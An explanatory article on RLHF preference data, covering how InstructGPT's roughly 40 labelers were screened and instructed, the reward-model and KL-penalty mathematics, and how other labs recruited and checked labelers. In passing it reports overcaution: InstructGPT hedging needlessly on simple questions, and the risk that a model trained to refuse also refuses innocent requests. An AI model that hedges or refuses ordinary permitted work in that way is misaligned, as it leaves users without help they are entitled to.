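# How well small, screened groups of paid workers represent users in preference data for language models

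## How do a few paid workers' judgments shape a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two stages. Pre-training fits the program to a very large body of human writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. For post-training, developers have long relied on paid workers, called labelers, who write example answers and judge which of several outputs is better. The labelers whose judgments go into one training dataset form its pool. The best-known method for using their judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

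The groups of workers who supply preference data are tiny compared with the public that uses the models. In 2022, OpenAI tuned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 labelers chosen by a screening test. Whether such a group can represent a model's users depends partly on who its members are and partly on how the training procedure uses their judgments, since that determines how much one person's opinion can affect the model. InstructGPT is the best-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps and reports the size of each dataset.

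### The model before tuning

A model trained only to predict text can give the right answer and still be a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, named George W. Bush but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

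*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the untuned model as a "document generator", which is roughly accurate because its training objective rewards likely text, and rambling or abusive text can be very likely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) similarly says that a pre-trained model tends to reproduce whatever patterns its training data contained, including harmful and biased speech. Somebody has to tell the model which of the many likely continuations a person would want.

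### Step one: imitation

The InstructGPT labelers first wrote demonstrations, which are answers to prompts for the model to imitate. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations using the usual method, predicting the next word, but on text written by its labelers.

The labelers also wrote most of the prompts, so at this stage they largely decided which requests the set contained as well as what a good answer looked like. They wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in this set, and customers of OpenAI's commercial interface supplied the other 1,430. The researchers built several prompts from a single labeler's template, so the set contained fewer separate ideas than prompts.

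### Step two: a model of the labelers' preferences

Imitation is limited because a demonstration shows one acceptable answer but not which other answers are worse. In the second step, the labelers therefore ranked four to nine of the model's outputs for each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into comparisons, which are judgments that one output is better than another for the same prompt. Researchers call a set of these comparisons preference data.

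From this data OpenAI trained a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. For each comparison the training procedure tries to make the following loss small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the output the labeler preferred, y_l the one ranked lower, and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Lambert explains that this model gives every item a hidden strength and treats each observed preference as a noisy reading of those strengths. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave the probability unchanged.

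Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of mortgages, and the reward model scores a plain answer 2.0 and a technical answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a labeler will prefer the plain answer. If she does, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If she prefers the technical answer, the gap in the formula becomes −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Her choice also has about 4.5 times as strong an effect on the scores in the second case, because the effect on the gap is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the answer she chose.

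The same arithmetic determines what happens when labelers disagree. If 100 labelers judge this pair and 70 prefer the plain answer while 30 prefer the technical one, the total loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a 70% chance that a labeler prefers the plain answer. That means scoring the plain answer higher by log(70/30), or about 0.85. The other 30 labelers' preference only narrows this gap.

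### Step three: tuning against the scores

The last step uses no new judgments from labelers. The language model from step one writes an output for a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts from its customers and went through them repeatedly, producing about 256,000 outputs.

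The model does not simply chase the score. The quantity to maximize, averaged over the model's own outputs, is

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model under tuning gives to output y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model from step one gave to it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two models have come apart. In words, the objective is the reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. (InstructGPT's main version had a further term, for continued good prediction of ordinary web text, because tuning had worsened the model's results on some standard language tests.)

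The coefficient β sets how heavily the model is penalized for departing from the starting model. Suppose tuning makes some output 100 times as likely as it was. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.09 of a reward point at OpenAI's setting of 0.02 and 9.2 points at a setting of 2. If β is zero, the model can drift freely toward strange outputs that the reward model scores too highly, while a very high β means the model hardly changes and the labelers' rankings have little effect. When the InstructGPT researchers tried a range of values, people rated the results poorly at both 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

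When β is low, tuning can turn a slight preference among the labelers into a strong one in the model. At the exact optimum of this objective, tuning multiplies the odds between two outputs by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. A gap of only 0.1 corresponds to labelers splitting 52.5 to 47.5, yet at β = 0.02 it multiplies the odds by e^5, or nearly 150. Real training runs stop short of that optimum, so this figure shows the direction of the effect, not its measured size.

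### How much rests on each labeler

OpenAI has not published how the work divided among the 40. The last column below assumes an equal split, with one labeler per prompt.

| Dataset | Training prompts | What labelers supplied | Prompts per labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 13,000 | one written answer per prompt | about 320 |
| Rankings | about 33,000 | an order over 4 to 9 outputs | about 830 |
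| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | nothing | 0 |

On that assumption, each person accounts for 2.5% of the preference data, and anyone who worked longer hours accounts for more. Using one labeler per prompt covers many prompts cheaply, but if that labeler ranks a poem first, the dataset doesn't show whether another labeler would have ranked it last.

For judging whom the data represents, the sample size is closer to 40 people than to a million comparisons. Ranking K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so 4 outputs give 6 and 9 outputs give 36. Over 33,000 prompts, this comes to between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, less the ties, which the researchers dropped. But all 36 comparisons from one ranking reflect the same person's opinion, and a labeler who cares most about brevity will show that preference in nearly all of them. This overlap also caused a technical problem. When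 the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they switched to processing all comparisons from one prompt together.

The 40 labelers still had a large effect, and it took little extra computation. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. But the main judges came from the same pool that had supplied the training data, so the 85% is a better measure of how well the model fits its labelers than of how well it fits the customers who sent in the prompts.

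### Why a taste spreads to prompts the labeler never saw

The reward model has to generalize from the labelers' rankings, because the third step needs scores for outputs that no labeler has read. It uses the same parameters for all prompts, and it learns whichever features of the text help to predict the winner of a comparison, such as length, hedging, a bulleted list or a friendly opening. If a labeler who likes bulleted lists has ranked many recipes, the reward model may learn to score lists highly in any answer, including one about tenancy law. The tuned model would then write lists for people who asked about other subjects too.

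The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the output, so it has no information about who made each judgment. If one labeler or group of labelers likes lists, the model cannot attribute that preference to them and learns only that outputs with lists tend to win.

InstructGPT hedged too much, sometimes replying to a simple question that there was no one answer. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. The labelers may have tended to favor outputs that hedged, and the reward model may then have learned that preference. The researchers ran no experiment to isolate the cause, but their explanation is what one would expect from the training method.

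Some quirks largely cancel out. If one labeler in 40 loves exclamation marks and another hates them, their comparisons pull the scores in opposite directions. But averaging doesn't remove a taste that most of the pool shares, whether it comes from their backgrounds or, as with hedging, from their instructions. It also doesn't remove the taste of a labeler who happened to rank most of the prompts on a narrow subject, because her rankings are nearly all the evidence there is on that subject. A bigger pool of the same sort of people would help with the narrow subjects but not with the shared tastes.

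Improvements generalize in the same way. Over 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English and very little of it was code, yet the tuned model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code. The strongest argument for a small pool of careful workers is that 40 people's judgments on tens of thousands of prompts can improve behavior far outside those prompts.

### Representative pools and diverse pools

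People who criticize or defend such a pool often use "representative" and "diverse" interchangeably. A representative pool has the same proportions of groups and views as a target population, while a diverse pool contains many different groups and views in any proportions.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users live in India and the other half live in 19 other countries. A pool with two labelers from each of the 20 countries is very diverse but not representative, because only 5% of the labelers are from India. A pool of 20 Indians and 20 people from the other countries would match the users by country but could still differ greatly from them in age, schooling or religion. A pool of 40 also can't proportionally represent a group that makes up 1% of users, because the group's share would be 0.4 of a labeler.

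Whether a pool of workers is representative depends on the population it is meant to represent. That population could be the customers who pay for access to the model, the end users of the products those customers build, whose interests may differ from the customers' own, or everyone who might use such a model in future. It could also be everyone the model affects, including people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose letter it summarizes for an employer. This last group is the broadest, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their pool was "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people affected by these models". They described InstructGPT as fitted to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves.

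Customers wrote about 27,000 of the 33,000 ranking prompts and all of the prompts for reinforcement learning, so they had a large influence on the topics. But the labelers decided which answers were good, and they often had to guess what the customer meant from the text of the prompt alone.

### Where human preference data stands in 2026

In the four years since InstructGPT, RLHF has become one part of a longer training sequence. Lambert describes current post-training as a mixture of imitation, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Where such a check exists, developers don't need labelers' judgments. Developers combine the approaches. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used automatic checks for reasoning problems and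 reward models for general preferences. Developers still rely on preference data for questions that have no single correct answer, such as how warmly to reply to someone who is panicking about a presentation.

Developers can also use AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons instead of paid workers. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this formally as replacing a human's probability of preferring one output with an AI's. Lambert estimates that a human judgment costs a dollar or more, while an AI's costs less than a cent. Some developers collect no new judgments. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes all the rewards for its RLHF stage from a reward model that others had already released publicly. Any human preferences that went into that reward model carry over to the new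 model, one step further removed from the people who held them.

None of this has made labelers obsolete. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* still calls RLHF the dominant technique for fitting language models to human goals and values, and according to Lambert, companies regard human data as a major technical advantage. That gives them a reason for secrecy, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but reveal little about how they carry it out. As a result, much of the public evidence about labeler pools still concerns 40 people who worked on a model from 2022.

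## How are the workers recruited, tested and instructed?

OpenAI recruited the 40 or so InstructGPT labelers through Upwork, a website where freelancers offer their services, and Scale AI, which supplies labeling work to AI developers. Even before testing, this limited the pool to people looking for freelance work at a computer. Candidates also needed good English because nearly all the data was in that language.

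Ouyang and colleagues then ran a screening test to find labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and could spot potentially harmful outputs. Earlier projects of this kind had mostly asked labelers to judge summaries, whereas InstructGPT's prompts covered many more tasks and occasionally raised controversial subjects. Someone who judges summaries well may still miss that a joke insults a religious minority.

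### The four criteria for joining the pool

One part of the test measured whether candidates could recognize sensitive text. The researchers collected prompts and outputs, some of which could provoke strong negative feelings because they were toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. They marked the sensitive ones themselves and measured how often each candidate's marks matched theirs.

In the part of the test most like the job itself, candidates also ranked several outputs for prompts from OpenAI's customers by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.

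For the written part, candidates answered a small set of sensitive prompts. A prompt might ask, for example, how to tell a devout parent that one has left the faith. The researchers scored every answer from 1 to 7 and averaged each candidate's scores.

The researchers also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. They asked this because they wanted the team as a whole to cover a broad range, but for legal reasons could not hire by demographic criteria. The researchers relied on candidates' own accounts of what they could recognize. By this measure, a straight man who says he can spot insults to gay men adds as much coverage as a gay man who says the same.

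Ouyang and colleagues used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement for the flagging and the rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They worked from anonymized results and looked for people who did well on every criterion. But the self-assessments had no passing score, and the researchers describe their final choice as subjective. They don't give the number of candidates when describing the selection, so readers can't work out what share passed.

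### What agreement with the researchers measures

Random guessing between two outputs produces 50% agreement, so the InstructGPT cutoff of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect match. This leaves room for differences of opinion, and the researchers probably would not have matched each other perfectly either. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarization project agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The tasks differed, so this is only a rough guide to how demanding the InstructGPT cutoff was.

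For flagging sensitive text, the same 75% agreement could be easy or hard to reach, depending on how many of the items were sensitive. If a quarter were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would agree with the researchers 75% of the time. A candidate who caught half of the sensitive items and wrongly flagged an equal number of others would get the same score, so agreement alone would not distinguish the two.

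A more serious problem is that the test can't separate an error from a good reason to disagree. A candidate might flag a joke because it uses a caste name as an insult, when the researchers had taken the word for an ordinary surname. She would lose marks for noticing something they missed. A few such items would not rule her out, and because the cutoffs were soft, the researchers could have kept her even if she fell below them. But they were looking for people with this kind of knowledge, and two of their four measures treated their own labels as correct. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* observes that testing labelers against the designers' labels makes sense if the labelers' job is to reproduce the designers' judgments.

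When a developer pays strangers to choose between two texts, some will click without reading, and comparing workers' answers with a researcher's is a cheap way to find them. But agreement with the researcher depends on understanding and taste as well as attention. A developer who only wants to exclude careless people can instead use questions that all attentive people would answer the same way.

### How instructions can reverse a ranking

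The labelers who passed judged outputs using written instructions from OpenAI, which the researchers revised during the project. In the version for the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful output rejects the premise instead of replying that the matter is unclear. A harmless output treats people with respect and avoids bad real-world advice.

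When its labelers were producing training data, OpenAI instructed them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness if these aims conflicted. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases.

Suppose a prompt asks for a persuasive leaflet claiming that a common vaccine causes infertility. One output is a fluent leaflet, and the other explains that the claim is false and declines to write one. A labeler would have had reason to rank the leaflet first under the training instructions but should rank it last under the evaluation instructions, even though her views on vaccines have not changed. The reward model learned from rankings made under the training instructions, so this kind of preference data records what people chose after being told what to value.

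Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have forced difficult design decisions, which they left for later work. The model would have had to refuse some requests, but the risks vary by application, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests. The evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, they say, those are what they really care about.

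The evaluation instructions still left room for personal judgment. A labeler could prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless output if it was much more helpful and not in a high-stakes field such as loan applications, therapy or medical advice. The instructions didn't define "much". In borderline cases, labelers were told to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task, so these choices depended on the individual labeler's taste.

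OpenAI stopped asking labelers whether an output was potentially harmful because the answer depended too much on speculation about how somebody would use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an output contained sexual content or denigrated a protected class. Changes like these help labelers, but judgments from different months may follow different rules as a result.

Even a simple task such as summarizing requires such choices. In the 2020 summarization project, the instructions listed six qualities of a good summary of a Reddit post, from capturing the essence of the post at the top to keeping its style at the bottom. Labelers were to give more weight to the qualities near the top. The instructions gave no fixed rule for trading one quality off against another, and said labelers would learn this through practice and feedback. For news articles, the researchers asked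 labelers to care less about fluent sentences, because the human-written summaries in that dataset had started out as bullet points. A labeler who hated choppy summaries would have had to set that preference aside to follow the instructions.

### Feedback after hiring

Most of the feedback meant to teach labelers came from the researchers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained the new labelers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes such a process in more detail. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group.

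New labelers were paid to train on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers stayed on the project if they reached a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with the researchers. They were paid by the hour, which reduced the incentive to rush, although the speed requirement increased it.

The checks continued after the real work started. About 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a common set, so the researchers could see where people differed and show the labelers those cases. Labelers could discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room, attend office hours or talk to a researcher by video. OpenAI fired the lowest performers over the course of the project. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a later project in which a second labeler often commented in detail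 on the first one's work, and the first could respond.

All this contact probably improved the data. People misread instructions, and a short conversation can correct a misunderstanding that would otherwise affect hundreds of comparisons. The contact also makes the labelers more alike. If two of them disagree about whether a sarcastic summary is acceptable and a researcher settles it in the chat room, their later judgments both reflect the researcher's answer. Discussion also seemed to increase agreement among the summarization researchers themselves, who agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons but about 95% of those they had discussed. This was not an experiment, and the comparisons they discussed may have differed in other ways.

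The researchers also worried that labelers' standards would shift over time, which they called labeler drift, so most batches included comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and summaries written by people. The rate at which labelers preferred one source to the other stayed roughly constant. This makes a large overall shift unlikely, though the check would have missed a change in taste that affected both kinds of summary equally.

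### Who decides the correct answers?

Other projects also tested their labelers but got the correct answers from different people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a forerunner of InstructGPT, Scale AI handled most of the quality control. It taught the task to a small number of trusted labelers and collected items on which several of them agreed, to use as benchmarks. Labelers also answered quality-control questions, and the project discarded the data of those who did poorly. Scale sometimes checked quality against a few labels from the researchers. Items on which the trusted labelers disagreed could not become benchmarks, so this method should mostly have caught carelessness and misunderstanding. It could still have penalized a view that none of the trusted labelers held.

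DeepMind took a similar approach with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), labelers began with 5 to 10 practice tasks written by the researchers, and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each one. For the comparison task and for judging whether Sparrow had broken a rule, the researchers also wrote test examples whose answers should have been clear to anyone who understood the instructions. They used data only from labelers who passed at least 75% of these checks. InstructGPT's soft cutoff was also 75%, but a candidate could miss it because she preferred a different style of answer, while a labeler who failed Sparrow's checks had probably misunderstood the task.

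Sparrow's labelers received unusually specific instructions. The researchers wrote 23 rules for the chatbot, including rules against threatening statements, stereotypes and financial advice. In one task, a labeler received a single rule, tried to lead the chatbot into breaking it, and then reported whether it had. Judging whether a response broke a specific rule leaves less to personal taste than judging which answer is less harmful, although people can still disagree about what counts as a stereotype. In a separate task, labelers picked the response they thought best, so their taste still shaped that part of the data.

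Meta's tests for its chatbot Llama 2-Chat were longer. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four of them:

- A 50-minute language test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the opening part to continue, and an average score of 4 on the rest.
- A set of 42 questions covered sensitive topics, the ranking of answers and two pieces of writing. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the writing.
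- In a test of 31 questions, candidates graded and ranked answers. Meta had collected its own team's responses beforehand, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26.
- Candidates then wrote responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts, and needed an average score above 4.

Meta's cutoff of more than 26 out of 31 required a score of at least 27, or 87%, compared with 75% for InstructGPT. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a high cutoff can be easy to meet if the questions are easy. But Meta said openly that its tests were meant to measure alignment with its guidelines and quality criteria. A person whose idea of a good answer differed from the team's on five of the 31 questions would have failed, however many users shared her view.

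Anthropic's researchers did not filter labelers by agreement for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers, so they spot-checked the conversations. This was quick and needed no answer key, but it relied on an untested link between writing and judgment. When the researchers later measured agreement between themselves and the labelers, it was about 63%, which they called poor. Low agreement could mean that the labelers were careless or that they held views the researchers did not share.

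Anthropic gave labelers light instructions and largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value for money as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Anthropic did tell labelers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward honest answers, but they still often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

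However, when Anthropic's researchers reviewed their labelers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. Each of the 20 supplied 4% on average, whereas an equal split among InstructGPT's 40 labelers would have been 2.5% each. Anthropic gave more weight to labelers' own views than OpenAI did, but most of those views came from fewer people.

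| Pool | Source of labelers | Number | Test | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | at least 21, who answered a survey | paid training, with minimum speed and agreement with researchers | lowest performance |
| InstructGPT, from Ouyang and colleagues | Upwork, Scale AI | about 40 | agreement with researchers, written answers, self-assessment | none described |
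| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | about 20 supplied most of the early data | researchers' impression of their conversations | very low-quality data |
| Sparrow, from *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* | an online crowdsourcing platform | at least 100, in one pilot | practice tasks and comprehension checks | passing under 75% of the checks, which excluded a labeler's data |
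| *Llama 2* | not named in its account of selection | not given in its account of selection | four tests of language, judgment and writing | none described, but reviewers rejected poor written answers |

Stricter selection does not always produce better data. The summarization researchers tried leaving out the labelers who agreed with them least, and this did not help the reward model. Judgments that labelers had marked as less confident were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than omitting them. These results count against heavy filtering. However, everyone in that pool had already passed the training stage, so the results don't show what would happen if a developer hired all applicants.

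### Limits on who could apply

Some of the strictest requirements applied before workers took any tests. Sparrow's labelers had to live in the United Kingdom, speak English as their first language and hold at least an undergraduate degree. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic invited only workers in the United States who held the "master" qualification, which the platform gives for a strong record.

Anthropic restricted who it recruited because its researchers had tried the general and international workforce on Mechanical Turk and judged the data to be of considerably lower quality. But they relied on spot checks rather than a systematic study. Someone spot-checking writing could easily mistake unfamiliar English for poor judgment, and nothing in the method would have revealed the error. Meta's requirement of 90% on a language test could similarly have excluded people who write imperfect English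 but know which answer would help them.

The form of payment also affects who does most of the work. Anthropic found that paying Upwork workers by the hour made it easier to encourage very good conversations, while Mechanical Turk workers, whom it paid by the task, produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the datasets. When a developer doesn't limit how many judgments each person can give, the fastest workers' preferences count for more, whether or not they are typical.

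Labelers may also remove themselves from particular subjects. DeepMind let Sparrow's labelers skip tasks and rules that might distress them, without penalty, and two mentioned skipping a dialogue about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable. In 12 of 533 surveys taken after the task of provoking rule violations, labelers said it had affected their well-being more than similar work without harmful language. Letting people skip tasks is a decent way to treat them, but it means that people who find a subject painful will be scarcer among those who judge it, even though some of them may know it best.

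### What researchers do with the judgments afterward

Even an accepted answer may be edited before it enters the training data. At Meta, content managers reviewed the labelers' written answers. They approved those that met the guidelines, corrected small faults of grammar, structure or style, and rejected those that needed major changes. The model therefore imitated text shaped by both the labelers' and the reviewers' taste.

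Meta also excluded some comparisons because of what the labeler had chosen. Labelers in its safety project picked the better of two responses, and the dataset recorded whether each response was safe. *Llama 2* reports that the researchers left out every comparison in which the labeler preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer response. A developer may have good grounds for refusing to train on a preference for bomb-making instructions. But the excluded comparisons could have contradicted that belief, and without them the data can't show how often people prefer an unsafe response to a safe one.

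Meta's instructions for written answers also told labelers to put harmlessness above informativeness and helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic response. OpenAI used the reverse order when it trained InstructGPT. With these instructions, the two companies would have collected different judgments even from the same 40 people. A difference between two models' behavior therefore can't by itself show that their labelers came from different populations.

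In the Anthropic and Meta projects, the labelers wrote the prompts as well as judging the answers, so they didn't have to guess what a customer had meant. But this means that labelers, rather than users, chose the subjects. If nobody in the pool has dealt with an immigration office, the data may contain no judgments on how a model should help with a visa application.

### Recruitment in 2025 and 2026

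Much less is publicly known about current practice, because providers are secretive, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reports that existing projects differ strikingly in how they select, instruct and check labelers, and that technical reports often give only part of the reasoning or none. In most cases, an outsider can't tell how many labelers contributed to a 2026 model, where they live, what test they passed or how many candidates failed it. The detailed accounts from 2019 to 2023 are evidence of what developers did then, but the same tests or pool sizes may not apply now.

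Using a data vendor can make it harder for a developer to describe the workers. In the 2019 project, Scale AI chose the trusted labelers and ran most of the checks, so the researchers would have needed information from Scale to describe the pool fully. A developer that buys finished comparisons today might also know little about the people who made them.

Developers also have a growing reason to recruit workers with professional credentials, because ordinary labelers can't reliably judge a long legal analysis or a treatment plan. Sparrow's degree requirement was an early, mild version of this requirement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that if labelers are there to provide evidence on difficult matters, developers should prioritize people with relevant expertise and may exclude others. That works well for questions of fact. A panel of oncologists can tell whether a model has described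 a treatment correctly, but their training doesn't make them typical of patients when the question is how bluntly to state the odds of survival.

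## Whose judgment is the pool supposed to stand for?

Oncologists and patients who choose between the same two medical answers from a model are doing different jobs. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto divides labelers' work into three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. The role determines whom a developer should recruit, how it should check their work and how it should interpret their disagreements.

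### Extension, evidence and authority

In extension, labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. A labeler should choose the output she thinks the designers would choose, even if she prefers the other. The developer should therefore hire people who predict the designers' choices well, and can test them by comparing their answers with the designers'. If two trained labelers disagree, one has probably misread the designers, or the instructions were unclear, so the designers can overrule either labeler without losing anything.

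When labels serve as evidence, labelers tell the developer something the developer doesn't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe. In that case the developer needs people with the relevant knowledge, and agreement among them suggests that they have found the answer. If the developer wants to learn what a community thinks, it needs a representative sample of the community or people who know its views well. High agreement is not a sign of quality here, because a divided community should produce divided labels. A 60–40 split may be the correct finding, and a majority vote would discard it.

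When labelers act as an authority, their decision counts because of who they are. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature". He doubts that one labeler could have this authority alone, but thinks a group could if it were a random or representative selection from the population and the developer consented to its authority. The developer can still write the questions and then leave the decisions to the group, as a government does with an independent agency. When labelers disagree, the losing side has not made an error, and the developer needs a fair rule for settling the disagreement.

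Adding labelers usually strengthens evidence about facts, but only if each labeler is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose five labelers judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If a shared blind spot lowers each labeler's chance to 40%, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, and adding more people with the same blind spot lowers that figure further. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and it explains why evidence about harm calls for a diverse pool. OpenAI used a single labeler for most InstructGPT comparisons, so those judgments did not come from a majority vote.

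A developer can sometimes combine roles. Evidence and authority can go together, as they do in a jury. People accept its verdict partly because the jurors are likely to reach the truth and partly because they were chosen at random. Extension and evidence usually conflict, since the designers' opinion and the outside standard will differ somewhere. Coyne allows one exception, which matters for InstructGPT, because the designers may themselves want the model to follow an outside standard, such as a community's view of what is offensive.

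### Four questions about one joke

Suppose a user asks for a joke about confession, and the model writes one in which a priest repeats a parishioner's secret in the pub. Someone raised outside the Catholic Church may find it mild, but some Catholics would find it insulting because priests are forbidden to reveal what they hear in confession.

| Role | Question for the labelers | Suitable labelers | Meaning of a 70–30 split |
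|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does the joke break the developer's policy on religion? | people who know the policy well | some misapplied the policy, or it is unclear |
| Evidence about a fact | Does the joke misstate the Church's rules? | people who know the rules | some lacked the knowledge |
| Evidence about opinion | Would Catholics find the joke offensive? | a representative sample of Catholics, or people who know their views | Catholics are divided |
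| Authority | Should the model write jokes like this at all? | a random sample of the public | the public is divided, and a voting rule must settle the matter |

Suppose the developer has 40 screened labelers, two of them Catholic. If its policy allows jokes about clergy but forbids mocking people for their beliefs, all 40 can learn to apply it, even if they disagree with it. If the developer asks whether Catholics would be offended, the 38 who aren't Catholic have to guess how other people feel. The labelers' views on whether the model should write such jokes have no special authority, because they were neither elected nor chosen by lottery. A random sample of 4,000 adults would have a better claim to decide, but would probably apply a 50-page policy badly because many of them wouldn't read all of it.

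Labelers also need to know whose standards to apply. Coyne points out that a labeler reading InstructGPT's instructions could take "harmless" to mean harmless by company policy, by her own standards or by her community's. If labelers interpret the word differently, the preference data mixes answers to different questions, which he calls fragmentation. He suggests this may partly explain why labelers often agree so little.

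### The case for a small, trained pool

Labelers and researchers can understand a task differently, as an early OpenAI project shows. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained models to summarize texts using 60,000 human judgments per task. The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. OpenAI's next summarization team judged that researchers considered such summaries fairly poor, although labelers considered them good.

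*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that labelers, who were in close contact with the researchers, agreed with them on 77% of a set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. This shows that the labelers had learned to judge much as the researchers did. The researchers also changed their models and their schedule for collecting data, so the better summaries can't be credited to that contact alone. Such close agreement is harder to achieve with thousands of occasional workers. Ouyang and colleagues say they kept the InstructGPT pool small because it was easier to communicate at length with a few people who were doing the task full-time.

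However, the earlier labelers may have had good reason for their choices. When the 2019 researchers checked 30 summaries from each of the two datasets, the copying models were accurate in 26 and 29 of them, respectively, while a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries was accurate in 8 and 19. The labelers failed to reproduce the researchers' judgment, but their choices may show that readers prefer a dull, accurate summary to a fluent one that swaps two people's names.

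Close contact also helps a developer apply one policy consistently. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labeling, which records people's own beliefs, from prescriptive labeling, which applies a single belief written into guidelines. The researchers randomly assigned 60 labelers to three groups of 20, and each group judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

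| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The kappa of 0.20 implies that chance would have produced about 67% agreement, so the 73.9% figure greatly overstates how much the people who gave their personal feelings had in common. A short definition made no real difference, but detailed guidelines led 20 people to give nearly identical judgments.

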